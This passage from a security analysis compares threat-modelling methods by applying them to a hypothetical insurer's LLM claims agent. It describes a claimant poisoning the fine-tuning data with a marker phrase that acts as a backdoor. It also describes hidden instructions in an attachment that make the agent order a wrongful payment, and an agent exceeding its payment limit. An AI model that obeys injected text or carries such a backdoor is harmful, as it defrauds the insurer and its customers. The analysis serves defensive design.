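A careful team could put all these parties on a data-flow diagram as external entities, but it has less reason to think of them when it is drawing how the software handles a claim. Allegro's guide to containers explicitly covers outside systems, hardware, storage and people, so an analyst would probably find the contractor and the supplier without knowing anything about attacks on models.

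Because a language model can memorise past claims, its weights are a container for the training set as well as an asset. Under Allegro, a container needs controls strict enough for the most sensitive asset in it, so the weights would need to be kept at least as confidential as the claims. But the guide's categories of container are conventional, such as databases, servers, paper files and people. An analyst who did not already know about memorisation would be unlikely to list the weights as a container for customers' claims.

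### Poisoning as damage to an asset

Allegro's questionnaires contain 31 questions for each asset, or 62 for these two. They cover whether employees, outsiders, technical faults or disasters could lead to the disclosure, modification, loss or interruption of the asset.

One question in the questionnaire is whether an outsider could access a technical container and leave the asset "modified so that it is not usable for intended purposes". Outsiders include people who have a legitimate business relationship with the organisation, so claimants count. The training set's containers include mail intake and the claims agent, and its intended purpose is to teach the model to decide claims well. A competent analyst who combined these points would probably ask whether a claimant could submit claims that teach the model to decide badly.

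Poisoning is therefore *prompted* under Allegro, whereas it was only recordable under STRIDE and PASTA. This is a close call, because the company has to choose the training set as a critical asset. A team that profiled only the customer records would not be prompted to consider poisoning. The analyst also has to treat sending a letter as a way of getting at a container, which more naturally means breaking into a computer. And the analyst is more likely to think of ordinary false claims than of a hidden marker phrase.

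An analyst who did think of the marker phrase could fill in the risk worksheet like this. The *actor* is a claimant. The *means* is a series of claims containing the phrase, and the *motive* is to get a later claim with the same phrase paid. The *outcome* is modification of the training set, which breaches the requirement for honest claims and sound decisions. The *consequences* are wrongful payments, the work of finding and removing the marked claims, and perhaps complaints and a fine.

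### A score of 32

To score a risk, the team multiplies the rank of each impact area by the severity of the impact there, then adds up the results:

S = Σ rᵢ × vᵢ

where rᵢ is the rank of area i, with the most important area getting the highest number, and vᵢ is 3 for a high impact, 2 for a medium one and 1 for a low one. These are invented values for the poisoning case:

| Impact area | Rank | Impact | Score |
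|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 5 | High (3) | 15 |
| Reputation | 4 | Medium (2) | 8 |
| Fines | 3 | Medium (2) | 6 |
| Productivity | 2 | Low (1) | 2 |
| Safety | 1 | Low (1) | 1 |
| Total | | | 32 |

With five areas, the highest possible score is 45 and the lowest is 15, because even a negligible impact counts as 1. The score is useful only for ranking risks, since Caralli and colleagues state that the size of the gap between two scores has no meaning. Poisoning, at 32, would rank above a risk that scores 16, but that doesn't make it twice as bad.

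The score leaves out likelihood. Allegro lets a team rate each threat's probability as high, medium or low, but this is optional and affects only what the team does next. In Caralli and colleagues' example of a risk matrix, scores from 30 to 45 form the top band. The suggested response to a risk in that band is to reduce it if its probability is high (Pool 1), reduce or defer it if the probability is medium (Pool 2), and defer or accept it if the probability is low (Pool 3). The same score of 32 could therefore lead the insurer to act at once or to do nothing, depending on a probability it has little basis for estimating.

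The score also doesn't show how much money is at stake. If the insurer counts any loss above €100,000 as high, losses of €150,000 and €15 million both get 15 points.

When a score is near the edge of a band, a small change in judgement can move the risk to a different pool. If the team judged that fines would be low rather than medium, the total would fall from 32 to 29, which is in the middle band. A high-probability risk would then move from Pool 1 to Pool 2.

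The ranking of impact areas can also give a surprisingly low score to a risk that could kill someone. On the insurer's ranking, such a risk would score only 17 if its impact in every other area were low. The hospital in the worked example puts safety first, yet the same risk would score only 25 there and still fall in the middle band. In practice, a death would probably raise the scores for reputation and fines too, and the guidance tells teams not to accept any risk with serious consequences, whatever its score.

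The arithmetic needs checking, even though it is simple. One of the hospital's completed worksheets gives a medium financial impact 4 points, but under the hospital's own ranking it is worth 8. Either the rating is wrong or the total should be 24 instead of 20.

If the insurer decides to reduce the poisoning risk, it chooses controls for each container. At mail intake, it could look for groups of claims with unusually similar wording. At the closed-claims database, a claims officer could check a sample before each fine-tuning run. The insurer could also require the contractor to have two people label the same examples and compare their answers. A patient fraudster might still get some marked claims through, so the insurer records that remaining risk on the worksheet.

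### Keeping the assessment up to date

An Allegro assessment describes an organisation at one moment. A team's first assessment of a single asset can take several days, so the insurer is unlikely to repeat it after every monthly fine-tuning run. Caralli and colleagues recommend repeating it after any significant change, but warn that many small changes can add up unnoticed. A new labelling contractor or original model should clearly count as significant. For routine runs, a yearly review might be enough if the insurer also tests the model each month.

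Shevchenko, Frye and Woody (2018) write in *Threat Modeling for Cyber-Physical System-of-Systems* that OCTAVE won't fit well into any development cycle, because it evaluates an organisation and not a specific system. Caralli and colleagues, however, suggested that a team could use Allegro to set security requirements before building a system. That seems plausible for the claims assistant, since the company could list the labelling contractor and the model's supplier before signing a contract with either.

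There is little evidence of how many threats OCTAVE finds. Shevchenko, Frye and Woody rate its results as consistent when a team repeats the analysis, but they admit they can only speculate about how effective the methods they compare are. They also published their evaluation through the institute that created OCTAVE. Caralli and colleagues draw on years of teaching the method and watching organisations use it, including Clark County in Nevada, which helped test Allegro. They learned where users struggled. Some, for example, couldn't turn the original method's generic threat trees into realistic scenarios. But Caralli and colleagues don't report how many threats users found or missed, so their findings can't be compared with the recall figures for STRIDE.

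### Harm while every asset is intact

Allegro's four outcomes all concern information, which can be seen by someone who shouldn't see it, changed, lost or made unavailable. A model can cause harm without any of these. For example, an agent that wrongly refuses honest claims from one part of town could damage the insurer's reputation and bring a large fine, even while its weights remain secret, unaltered and available.

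Allegro doesn't require an attacker, since its questionnaires include accidents, software defects and power cuts, but any cause has to lead to one of the four outcomes. When the agent pays too readily, none of them has happened. The weights are as the fine-tuning job left them, and the customer records are correct. The impact areas include money, but the team reaches them only after it has named something that happened to an asset, so this failure is classed as *outside*.

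The altered photo is also *outside*, though less clearly. The claimant changes his own photo before he sends it, and the model misjudges it without any change to its weights. Allegro has no outcome for a mistaken judgement. The closed claim now contains a false description of the damage, which arguably breaches the integrity requirement. But that description doesn't cause the payment, because both result from the model's mistake.

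An analyst who knows about prompt injection could record the injected instruction as modification and list the €480 as a consequence. If only the agent and the claims officers may enter a decision on a claim, a claimant whose attachment dictates the decision has in effect changed the record without permission. An analyst who doesn't know about prompt injection would probably look for viruses in the attachment, since the questionnaire includes malicious code. The questions are about what could happen to the information in the claims agent, and they don't lead the analyst to consider what an outsider could make the agent do.

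A team could widen the method by treating a service, such as the correct settlement of small claims, as the asset. The original OCTAVE allowed systems and services as assets, and Caralli and colleagues planned to bring business processes and services into Allegro. The team would still need a fifth outcome, for a service that runs normally but gives wrong results. Without it, Allegro's worksheets can record only one later effect of the overpayments, that the doubtful claims return the next month as training examples of good decisions, and not the money already paid out.

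## How does Trike treat an AI agent that has permission to act?

An OCTAVE team looks at what could happen to the insurer's information, but the claims agent can also spend the insurer's money. Trike deals with this more directly. The team first lists what each party is allowed to do to each asset, then looks for ways someone could exceed those permissions or stop others from using theirs.

Eddington, Larcom and Saitta (2005), in *Trike v1 Methodology Document*, present Trike as a framework for security audits that should produce threat models reliably and repeatably. They say it differs from other methods in its high level of automation, its formality and its defensive perspective. The document is a draft, and they warn that parts are experimental and need more testing on real systems.

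### From requirements to attack trees

Shevchenko and colleagues describe the procedure, which has six main steps:

1. List the system's actors, its assets, the actions it should support and the rules on those actions. This is the requirements model.
2. Put the model into a matrix with a row for each actor and a column for each asset. Each cell has four parts, for creating, reading, updating and deleting the asset. The analyst marks each part as allowed, disallowed or allowed under rules, and sets out any rules in a rule tree.
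3. Draw a data-flow diagram and match each element with the actors and assets it involves.
4. Go through the diagram and identify threats. Every threat is either an elevation of privilege, where an actor does something the matrix forbids, or a denial of service, where an actor can't do something the matrix permits.
5. Make each threat the root of an attack tree.
6. Rate the risks on five-point scales.

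The actors in eSecurity Planet's *Selecting a Threat Risk Model for Your Organization, Part Two* (2016) are people, such as an administrator or an anonymous user. The claims agent needs its own actor row because it decides when to pay, whereas ordinary software would hardly need one, since it does what its users tell it to.

Here is a small matrix for the claims assistant. Updating a payment means changing its amount or recipient, and deleting it means cancelling it.

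| Actor | Customer record | Payment | Training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Create: no. Read: own record only. Update: no. Delete: no. | Create: no. Read: own payments only. Update: no. Delete: no. | Create: no. Read: no. Update: no. Delete: no. |
| Claims officer | Create: no. Read: yes. Update: yes. Delete: no. | Create: yes. Read: yes. Update: no. Delete: no. | Create: no. Read: yes. Update: yes. Delete: yes. |
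| Claims agent | Create: no. Read: only for the claim in hand. Update: no. Delete: no. | Create: only up to €500. Read: yes. Update: no. Delete: no. | Create: yes. Read: no. Update: no. Delete: no. |

Filling in the bottom row is useful even before anyone looks for threats, because it makes the team take 12 decisions about the agent that it might otherwise leave to whoever connects the tools. For example, the data-flow diagram shows customer records reaching the agent, but not whose records they are. If the look-up tool accepts any customer number, the agent can read every customer record the company holds, although the matrix limits it to the claim in hand. The engineers can fix this by having the surrounding program supply the customer number, so that nothing in a claimant's letter can change it.

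Trike's four actions are enough for an agent whose tools look up records and order payments, but they may not be enough for one that writes and runs code. According to eSecurity Planet, Trike's creators considered a fifth action, "invoking", for systems whose main function includes moving and executing code, but dismissed it as too rare to matter. That was reasonable in 2005, but a team modelling a coding agent today should probably add it.

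### Forty threats

Once the matrix is complete, deriving the threats takes little imagination. Octotrike's *Hands-On Threat Modeling with Trike v1* (2005), a conference presentation from the Trike project, states that software can generate them automatically from the requirements. For the entry "agent creates payment, only up to €500", there are four possibilities:

| | The payment is within the rule | The payment breaks the rule |
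|---|---|---|
| The agent makes the payment | No threat | Elevation of privilege |
| The agent can't make the payment | Denial of service | No threat |

The entry therefore gives two threats. The agent could pay more than €500, or something such as a flood of junk claims could stop it from making a payment it should be able to make.

The same logic covers the rest of the matrix. A "no" gives one elevation of privilege, a "yes" gives one denial of service, and a rule gives one of each. The matrix has 23 entries marked "no", nine marked "yes" and four with rules, so the total is

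23 + 9 + (2 × 4) = 40

Of these 40 threats, 27 are elevations of privilege. STRIDE's standard table gave only four questions of that kind for the whole claims assistant, so Trike focuses much more on the misuse of authority.

Some automatically generated threats make no sense. In 2011, on *trike devel*, the developers' mailing list on SourceForge, Saitta asked for a way to mark these threats in the project's spreadsheet. Larcom replied that the spreadsheet should already grey them out, and that any it missed indicated a fault in the model, the spreadsheet or the method.

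The analyst then works out how each remaining threat could happen. For "agent pays more than €500", the analyst uses the diagram to trace the threat to flow 4, which carries orders to the payment service. In one branch of the attack tree, the agent sends an order for €5,000 and the service accepts it because the limit is only in the agent's written instructions. In another, an intruder changes the limit in the service's settings. The first branch is possible because a language model may not follow its instructions, so the payment service has to check the amount itself.

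Trike's derivation should give every team the same threats, an advantage over STRIDE, where teams' results varied greatly. But this requires the teams to start from the same matrix, and they could easily disagree about what an agent should be allowed to do.

### How far to trust the agent

The risk ratings are less precise than the matrix. For each asset, the analyst rates both kinds of attack on a five-point scale for each of the four actions, so payments alone need eight ratings. The analyst also rates the risk each actor presents on a five-point scale, and records whether the actor may perform each action always, sometimes or never.

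The two published summaries disagree about whether a low or high number on the actor scale means more risk. Shevchenko and colleagues write that a lower number means a higher risk, while eSecurity Planet gives a trusted administrator a one and an anonymous user a high number. A team should choose a direction before scoring, or it may rate its own administrators as the highest risk.

On eSecurity Planet's version of the scale, the claims agent could reasonably get a two, since it is the company's own software and runs on the company's computers. It could also get a five, because it acts on letters from strangers. The five seems safer, because if a stranger's letter can determine what the agent does, the agent deserves no more trust than the stranger. Trike's scales allow either rating but give the team little help in choosing one, and Shevchenko and colleagues consider them too vague for a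 formal method.

### The payment that breaks no rule

When the injected instruction makes the agent order a €480 payment, the payment service sends the money because the order is genuine and the amount is below the limit.

This payment belongs at the top left of the table of four possibilities, where the agent makes a payment within the rule. The company has lost €480, but the agent's entry in the matrix gives no threat that describes the loss, even though the analyst made no mistake. The matrix records who may do what but not what a payment is for, so a justified payment and a fraudulent one look the same.

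Giving the agent more authority can therefore shorten its list of threats. The agent's row currently produces ten elevations of privilege and four denials of service. If the company let the agent perform every action on all three assets without restriction, the row would produce twelve denials of service and no elevations of privilege. The list would contain nothing about misuse of the agent's authority, even though the agent would be far more dangerous.

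The claimant's row partly makes up for this. A claimant isn't allowed to create a payment, so the matrix yields the threat "claimant creates a payment", and the analyst has to draw an attack tree for it. One branch is forging an order to the payment service, and another is getting the agent to place the order. An analyst who follows the second branch could well find the injected instruction. But every honest claimant also gets the agent to order a payment, by submitting a claim, and the matrix doesn't help the analyst work out what distinguishes a legitimate request from an attack.

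Potter (2016), in the magazine *;login:*, describes threats with an actor, an action, an asset and an outcome. He uses the outcome to rule out threats. If a stranger can log in to a server that holds only public data, nothing bad follows, so there is no threat. The insurer could instead use the outcome to include permitted actions that end badly. "Agent creates payment for damage that doesn't justify it" would then be a threat whatever the amount.

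### Tightening the rules

A defender of Trike could say that the insurer simply wrote a poor rule. Suppose the agent may create a payment only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The amount is no more than €500.
- The company has verified the claim.
- The company has not already made a payment on the claim.

Each condition adds a way to break the rule, which gives the analyst another threat to examine. The third condition is easy to enforce, because the payment service can look up earlier payments. It would prevent the agent from settling a €900 claim in two payments of €450, which the original rule allowed. It would also limit the damage from an injection. If an attachment contained instructions to pay €480 ten times, the company would lose €480 instead of €4,800, although the fraudster could file another claim.

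The effect of the second condition depends on who does the verifying. The table compares verification by the agent, by a conventional program that checks whether the policy is valid, and by a claims officer who examines the evidence.

| Wrongful payment | Stopped by "only once" | Stopped if the agent verifies | Stopped if a program verifies | Stopped if an officer verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
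| Second payment on the same claim | Yes | No | No | No |
| Payment on a lapsed policy | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Payment after poisoning | No | No | No | Probably |
| Payment for an altered photo | No | No | No | Probably |
| Payment after an injected instruction | No | No | No | Probably |
| Doubtful claim that the agent pays too readily | No | No | No | Probably |

If the agent verifies claims, the condition adds almost nothing, because whatever misled it into paying can also mislead it into marking the claim as verified. The program is more independent, but a fraudster with a valid policy passes its check. Only the officer would be likely to stop the four test cases, but would have to examine every claim. At ten minutes each, 10,000 payments a year would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about one person's working year. Some insurers might think that worthwhile, but it would remove most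 of the reason for having the agent.

The insurer could keep adding conditions, but according to Octotrike's *FAQ*, version 1 handles complicated business logic no better than other methods do, and the tool slows down when a rule has many clauses. More fundamentally, a rule that allowed only justified payments would have to specify which damage, photos and explanations justify which amounts. If the insurer could write such a rule, an ordinary program could apply it, and the company wouldn't need a language model to judge claims.

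### Two threats prompted, two recordable

Trike does better on the four test cases than its treatment of the €480 payment suggests, mostly because of the claimant's row.

Poisoning is *prompted*, though narrowly. In the matrix, a claimant may not create a training example, so the analyst has to consider how one might do it anyway. A claimant could break into the closed-claims store, but the diagram shows that filing a claim is easier, since the agent turns every finished claim into a training example. A competent analyst who noticed this would probably ask what a dishonest claimant could teach the model. But this depends on the team having listed training examples as an asset and keeping the entry at "no". If the team changed it to "yes" because honest claims have to get into the training set somehow, the threat would disappear from the analysis.

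The altered photo is *recordable* under Trike, as it was under STRIDE and PASTA, because it fits on the attack tree as another way to get the agent to order a payment.

The injected instruction is *prompted*, as it was under STRIDE, here through the threat "claimant creates a payment". A team that examined only the agent's row would miss that threat.

Trike can record the case with no attacker, which none of the methods discussed so far could do. An analyst who already suspects that the agent pays too readily can add a rule that doubtful claims must go to an officer. "Agent pays a doubtful claim" then counts as an elevation of privilege, because the agent is an actor and has done something it is not allowed to do, even without bad intentions. Somebody other than the agent would have to judge which claims were doubtful.

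### What happened to version 2

These verdicts apply to version 1. Octotrike lists two later versions, and the changes in version 1.5 are relevant to the €480 payment. Version 1.5 drops threat trees and adds security objectives and HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis). In this technique from the chemical industry, a team goes through a process step by step and considers how each step could go wrong.

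Octotrike's *HAZOP Analysis Using This Funky Spreadsheet I Made in My Back Yard* (2010) says that the analyst needs a step-by-step description of what the application does and a clear definition of the outcomes and attackers to guard against. One step in the claims assistant is "the agent decides whether the damage justifies a payment". An obvious failure is that the agent wrongly decides it does, as happens in all four test cases. The analyst would find this problem even if no permission was broken. But because the team also has to define attackers, it might still set aside overpayments that nobody intended.

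Version 2 is meant to include everything in version 1.5, along with partly automatic generation of threats from the system's architecture and a way to link attacks into chains. Octotrike describes it as "yet-to-be-documented", and the project has moved slowly. The FAQ, written when the developers were working on the tool in their spare time, gave early 2013 as the earliest date to expect it. In May 2015 a user asked the mailing list whether Trike was dead, and Saitta replied "Definitely not!" In November 2019 Larcom reported that the code for version 2 had no user interface and that she had yet to add most of the new method. The project's SourceForge page suggests using something else in the meantime.

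Octotrike's *Tools* recommends the version 1.5 spreadsheet, first officially released in 2012, to anyone who isn't a developer. The spreadsheet works best with Excel 2011, and its documentation is incomplete. Trike's developers no longer maintain the older desktop tool, which can't import or export files.

An insurer could still build the matrix in any spreadsheet, since 36 entries are easy to manage by hand. But Octotrike found that people struggle to understand a model with more than about a dozen actors and a dozen assets, which already makes 576 entries, and it advises splitting such a system into smaller ones. A company with many agents, each with its own tools, could reach that size quickly. It would also have little evidence that Trike is worth the effort, since Shevchenko and colleagues cite no experiment that measured how many threats a Trike team finds or misses.

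## Does VAST suit AI systems that change every few weeks?

Unlike Trike, VAST has software that a company still develops and sells. VAST stands for Visual, Agile and Simple Threat modelling, where "Agile" refers to building software in short rounds called sprints, usually a few weeks long. An insurer that edits its agent's instructions every week and fine-tunes the model every month works at about that pace, but most of those changes don't alter the diagram that a VAST analysis starts from.

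### Two diagrams of the claims assistant

VAST uses separate models for developers and infrastructure teams because, according to ThreatModeler, whose software underlies the method, the two groups have different security concerns. Developers draw an *application threat model* as a process-flow diagram, which shows an application's features and how they communicate. Infrastructure teams draw an *operational threat model*, which resembles a data-flow diagram but shows the system from an attacker's point of view.

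The application model of the claims assistant could follow one claim through five steps:

1. The claimant sends a form, a letter and photos.
2. The agent reads them and looks up the policy.
3. The agent decides whether to pay.
4. The agent orders a payment or refers the claim to an officer.
5. The agent files the finished claim.

The operational model would start outside the company, at the server that receives claims. An attacker who broke into that server might reach the machine that runs the agent, and from there steal the credentials for ordering payments or copy the model weights. The infrastructure team would follow this route and check what protects each machine.

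The process-flow diagram shows the decision to pay as a separate step, whereas the data-flow diagram hides it inside the claims agent. A developer looking at step 3 may well ask what the decision depends on. However, the developer could easily leave the fine-tuning job out of the process-flow diagram, since no claimant or officer uses it.

### From a component to a ticket

ThreatModeler describes automation, integration and collaboration as the pillars of VAST but doesn't explain how they work. Such automated tools usually rely on a library of components, such as "web form" or "database", which lists known threats to each component and countermeasures for them. The user builds a diagram from these components and sets their properties, such as whether they hold personal data. The tool then sends the relevant threats and countermeasures to the team's task tracker, where each becomes a ticket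 alongside the programming work.

If D is the set of components in the diagram, with their properties, and L(c) is the library's list of threats for component c, the complete threat list T is

T = ⋃ L(c), for all c in D

For mail intake, one ticket might be "scan attachments for malicious code". A developer with little security training can work from such a ticket, and is more likely to see it than a recommendation in a long report. But the tickets cover only the threats in the library. If the entry for "language model" doesn't include prompt injection, the team gets no ticket for it and may conclude that the agent is safe.

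### A method with one vendor

Shevchenko and colleagues list scalability and consistent results among VAST's features but note that it has little public documentation. Their account draws partly on a 2016 post by ThreatModeler. Consistent results are plausible because the same components and library should always produce the same list, but that list could miss the same threats every time. No independent trial of how many threats VAST finds has turned up so far.

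The vendor, ThreatModeler, makes much stronger claims, saying that the method scales to thousands of threat models. In a press release, ThreatModeler (2026) says customers have reported tenfold productivity improvements and 50% cost savings within a year, but does not say how they measured either.

The same press release, from 8 January 2026, announced that ThreatModeler had acquired IriusRisk and described the two products as the top two platforms for large organisations. Paladin Capital Group, an investor in IriusRisk, confirms the sale in *Paladin led IriusRisk’s Series A and B rounds*. Schwartz (2026) reports a price of over $100 million in *Invictus-backed cybersecurity company ThreatModeler acquires competitor IriusRisk for over $100 million*, though the companies disclosed no terms.

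ThreatModeler says in its customer FAQ that it completed its merger with IriusRisk on 30 December 2025 and will eventually combine the two products. It promises to support both until then. Customers who want to leave ThreatModeler can therefore no longer do so by switching to IriusRisk. If the company also combines the two threat libraries, customers' threat lists could change even though their own systems haven't.

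### Threat modelling in short sprints

Independent research suggests that VAST is meant to solve a real problem. *Challenges and Experiences with Applying Microsoft Threat Modeling in Agile Development Projects* (Cruzes, Jaatun and colleagues, 2018) reports that developers can find threat modelling hard, especially in agile development, and that agile projects have not widely adopted it.

*Industrial Challenges in Secure Continuous Development* (Moyón, Angermeir and Mendez, 2024) reports on workshops held in 2019 and 2020 as part of case studies at three companies in highly regulated industries. Each participant chose up to five priorities from 15 security challenges. Doing threat modelling and adapting it throughout the sprints came third with 18 votes, after giving engineering teams security knowledge (26) and weighing security requirements against new features (25).

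The votes measure what practitioners found important, not whether any method helps. A component library could supply some of the missing security knowledge, and tickets would at least put security work on the same list as new features, though somebody would still have to decide which to do first. Other methods are also options, since Shevchenko and colleagues say that all 12 in their survey can work in agile projects, depending on the length of the sprint and how often the team repeats the analysis.

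### Threat lists written by a language model

A language model can also generate a threat list, so teams can repeat the process often with little effort. Two tools from 2025 show how good these lists are for conventional systems.

*Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that JP Morgan Chase built around prompts containing its threat modellers' working knowledge. An LLM reads an architecture diagram, describes the system in words, then lists threats and assigns STRIDE categories to them. This takes minutes, compared with weeks or months by hand.

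The bank tested the tool, running on GPT-4-Turbo, on eight of its real systems. For each system, an expert who had already modelled it by hand judged the results. The tool produced 246 threats, of which the experts rejected 85 as false positives, so its precision was 0.65. The experts called 16 of the rejected threats realistic, so their judgements were not entirely consistent. Crossman and colleagues couldn't use the experts' earlier threat models as a reference because these followed no common standard, so the study doesn't show how many threats Auspex missed. The experts were also volunteers who worked for the bank that built the tool.

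Auspex produced about 31 threats per system, including roughly 11 false ones. A team that ran it every week would have to reject more than 500 false threats a year.

Grofsky (2025) tested another tool, AegisShield, against 243 threats that experts had described in 15 published case studies. AegisShield generates three threats for each STRIDE category, or 18 per run, however complex the system is. Grofsky ran it 30 times on each case study, which gave 8,100 threats, and compared each expert threat with the generated threats in the same category. Software turned each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two descriptions with vectors a and b is

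similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Grofsky counted 0.7 or more as a close match. Of 21,870 comparisons, 1,594 (about 7%) reached that level. This doesn't mean that the other 93% of comparisons involved invalid threats, since two valid threats can easily differ from each other.

A run succeeded if at least one generated threat closely matched an expert's, and 397 of the 450 runs (88%) passed this lenient test. One case study contained 32 expert threats, so a run could miss 31 of them and still pass. Grofsky also reports a success rate of 85.4%, but this is the share of generated threats that the tool could link to a technique in the ATT&CK catalogue. A threat can have such a link without applying to the system.

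Only 71 of the 8,100 threats duplicated one from another run. If the insurer ran AegisShield again after a change, it would get 18 mostly new descriptions, and somebody would have to work out which described new threats and which reworded old ones.

Neither tool is specific to AI systems, and both start from a diagram or description of the system. If the insurer's description doesn't include the agent's instructions, neither tool's output can reflect a change in them.

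### The same diagram, a different agent

Besides the monthly fine-tuning, the claims assistant routinely changes in two other ways. About once a week, the claims department edits the prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives with every claim. The supplier of the original model also occasionally releases a new version, and the insurer bases its next fine-tuning run on it.

Suppose that in March a manager adds one sentence to the prompt: "If a document is missing, give the customer the benefit of the doubt." The agent starts paying claims it would have referred to an officer in February. VAST's two diagrams and the payment limit stay the same. Since D hasn't changed, T hasn't either. The team closed all its tickets in January, so the task tracker shows no remaining work.

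ThreatModeler also sells CloudModeler, a tool that connects to a company's live cloud environment and models its current state. It could reveal a server that nobody had added to the diagram, but it would probably not show an edited prompt, because the new prompt runs on the same server as the old one.

The insurer can fix this by treating a new model, prompt, tool or training set as a change to the design, even if the diagram stays the same. Its release software could calculate a checksum (a short code that changes when a file changes) for each one and compare it with the checksum of the last reviewed version. If they differed, it would open a ticket and keep the old version running until somebody closed the ticket. This would fit VAST well, because its users already work from tickets.

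The insurer would get 66 tickets a year from 52 prompt edits, 12 fine-tuning runs and perhaps two new versions of the original model. It couldn't hold a full threat-modelling session for each, so the review should depend on the change.

| Trigger | What could go wrong | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | The agent pays doubtful claims | A second person reads the edit; automatic tests |
| New version of the original model | Hidden instructions that used to fail now work | Full review of the agent; automatic tests |
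| New tool, or wider access for an old one | The agent can read or do more than it needs to | Full review of permissions |
| New training set | The model learns a fraudster's marker phrase | An officer checks a sample; automatic tests |

For the automatic tests, the insurer could keep 200 old claims for which officers have agreed on the right decision. The set should include doubtful claims, altered photos and attachments with hidden instructions. The insurer would run the old and new versions of the agent on all of them and look at the claims where their decisions differed. If eight decisions went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the change probably made the agent worse. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

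A fault that affects one claim in 1,000 has only about an 18% chance of appearing in a test set of 200. A backdoor would almost certainly stay hidden unless the set contained the marker phrase, so the officer still needs to check the training data.

The insurer should compare each new version with the one from its last full review as well as with last week's. If each weekly prompt edit raised the share of wrongful payments by 0.1 percentage points, a weekly comparison would probably not show the increase, but after a year the share would be more than five points higher.

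### Verdicts that depend on a private library

The verdicts on VAST assume a library of conventional threats. They are less certain than the verdicts on the other methods because they depend heavily on what the library contains.

Poisoning is *recordable*. The fine-tuning job could have a ticket about unauthorised changes to its data, but the team would respond by restricting access, and the fraudster needs no special access. The altered photo is also *recordable*, because the developers could add it at the step where the agent decides whether to pay, but the method doesn't lead them to ask whether a photo could fool the model.

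The injected instruction is also *recordable*, though this is a close call. An infrastructure team that takes the attacker's view of mail intake will certainly consider hostile attachments. But the team is looking for routes into the company's machines, so it will probably think of viruses rather than injected instructions. PASTA did better here because its abuse cases lead the team to consider how a claimant could misuse the agent's ordinary work.

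The case with no attacker is *outside* VAST because the operational model requires an attacker's point of view, and a library of known threats to components has no obvious place for an agent that works as intended but pays too readily. The review triggers could lead the insurer to notice this failure after a prompt edit, but they are an addition to VAST.

If the library has good entries for language models and fine-tuning jobs, the first three cases could all become *prompted*, even for a team that knows nothing about attacks on AI. An insurer should therefore ask to see those entries before buying the product.

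## Do the six methods together cover attacks on the model and its autonomous decisions?

A company that ran all six methods on the claims assistant would probably find two of the four test cases. The table lists the verdicts so far. The OCTAVE row is for the Allegro version.

| Method | Poisoning | Altered photo | Injected instruction | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Recordable | Recordable | Prompted | Outside |
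| LINDDUN | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| PASTA | Recordable | Recordable | Prompted | Outside |
| OCTAVE | Prompted | Outside | Recordable | Outside |
| Trike | Prompted | Recordable | Prompted | Recordable |
| VAST | Recordable | Recordable | Recordable | Outside |
| Best of the six | Prompted | Recordable | Prompted | Recordable |

The last row is the same as Trike's, so on these four cases the other five methods add nothing to Trike's best results. This is weaker support for Trike than it looks, because its verdict on poisoning depends on a single entry in the matrix, and OCTAVE gives the team a second way to find the same threat. The test cases also leave out much of what the other methods do well, such as finding the labelling contractor (OCTAVE) or the past claims that the model has memorised (LINDDUN).

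Using all six methods would be a lot of work. For the claims assistant, STRIDE gives 67 questions, LINDDUN 108 and OCTAVE Allegro 62, and Trike gives 40 threats, a total of 277 items before the team starts on PASTA's seven stages or VAST's tickets. Many of these items overlap, since several methods lead to the question of whether an intruder could change the training data. But none is about whether the agent judges a claim correctly, which is the problem in both the altered photo and the case with no attacker.

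### Four assumptions behind the gaps

To varying degrees, the six methods share four assumptions that the claims agent breaks.

The first is that a component does what its design says unless somebody interferes with it. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* says traditional threat modelling evolved around deterministic software, with known code paths and predictable inputs and outputs. Ordinary programs have bugs too, but a bug usually recurs when someone repeats the same input, and a programmer can trace it to particular lines of code. According to Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI*, an analyst can't reason about a single path or outcome in an AI system because its behaviour is non-deterministic. An analyst who sees a box labelled "claims agent" will look for ways to break into it, and may never consider that the agent could be wrong about a photo.

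Trike relaxes this assumption if the team gives the agent its own row, because the analyst must then consider whether the agent will follow its rules. The HAZOP technique in version 1.5 goes further by counting a wrong decision as a failure of the step where it occurs. VAST's process-flow diagram at least shows the decision as a separate step.

The second assumption is that harm requires someone to exceed their access. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), which gives definitions for use at Microsoft, defines both information disclosure and elevation of privilege by a lack of authorisation. Denial of service is the exception, because one of Shostack's examples is a packet that takes up seconds of processor time, and anyone is allowed to send a packet.

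Security engineers have long known that access controls can be bypassed through a *confused deputy*, a program with extensive privileges that acts on behalf of someone who lacks them. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, argues that the problem becomes much worse when the deputy is an agent with tools, since it may treat text in its data as a command. STRIDE and Trike can handle this case because someone still gets an action done that they are not allowed to do themselves. Both methods are much less effective when the agent makes a bad decision on its own.

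LINDDUN relaxes the second assumption for personal data, since a company can harm people with data it is entitled to hold. OCTAVE relaxes it for information. PASTA's abuse cases relax it slightly, because they start from functions the claimant is allowed to use.

The third assumption is that a flaw has a location and someone can fix it. According to Microsoft's guidance on threat-modelling AI, failures often occur where parts of a system meet rather than inside one part. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* gives the example of a scanner that flags a line of code for running a command. The warning is correct, but the greater danger, which no single line shows, is that a language model chose the command after reading text from a stranger.

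A team may know where a problem is and still have no fix for it. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, a white paper on threats to systems that use LLMs, calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable" and describes the best available defences against LLM problems as probabilistic. PASTA handles such problems better than its reliance on lists of known flaws suggests, because its attack trees can cover several components and its stage 7 records the risk that remains after countermeasures. OCTAVE's worksheets also have space to record remaining risk, though each threat still belongs to a particular container.

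The fourth assumption is that there is an attacker. PASTA and VAST make this assumption, while LINDDUN, OCTAVE and Trike can each record some unintended harms.

For each assumption, at least one of the six methods therefore allows exceptions, but usually only within its own subject. LINDDUN covers only personal data, for example, and OCTAVE only what happens to information. The agent that pays too readily breaks the second and fourth assumptions together, and neither LINDDUN nor OCTAVE covers that combination when the harm is a wrong payment. The injected instruction is easier to find because it fits both assumptions, since there is an attacker and he obtains something he has no right to.

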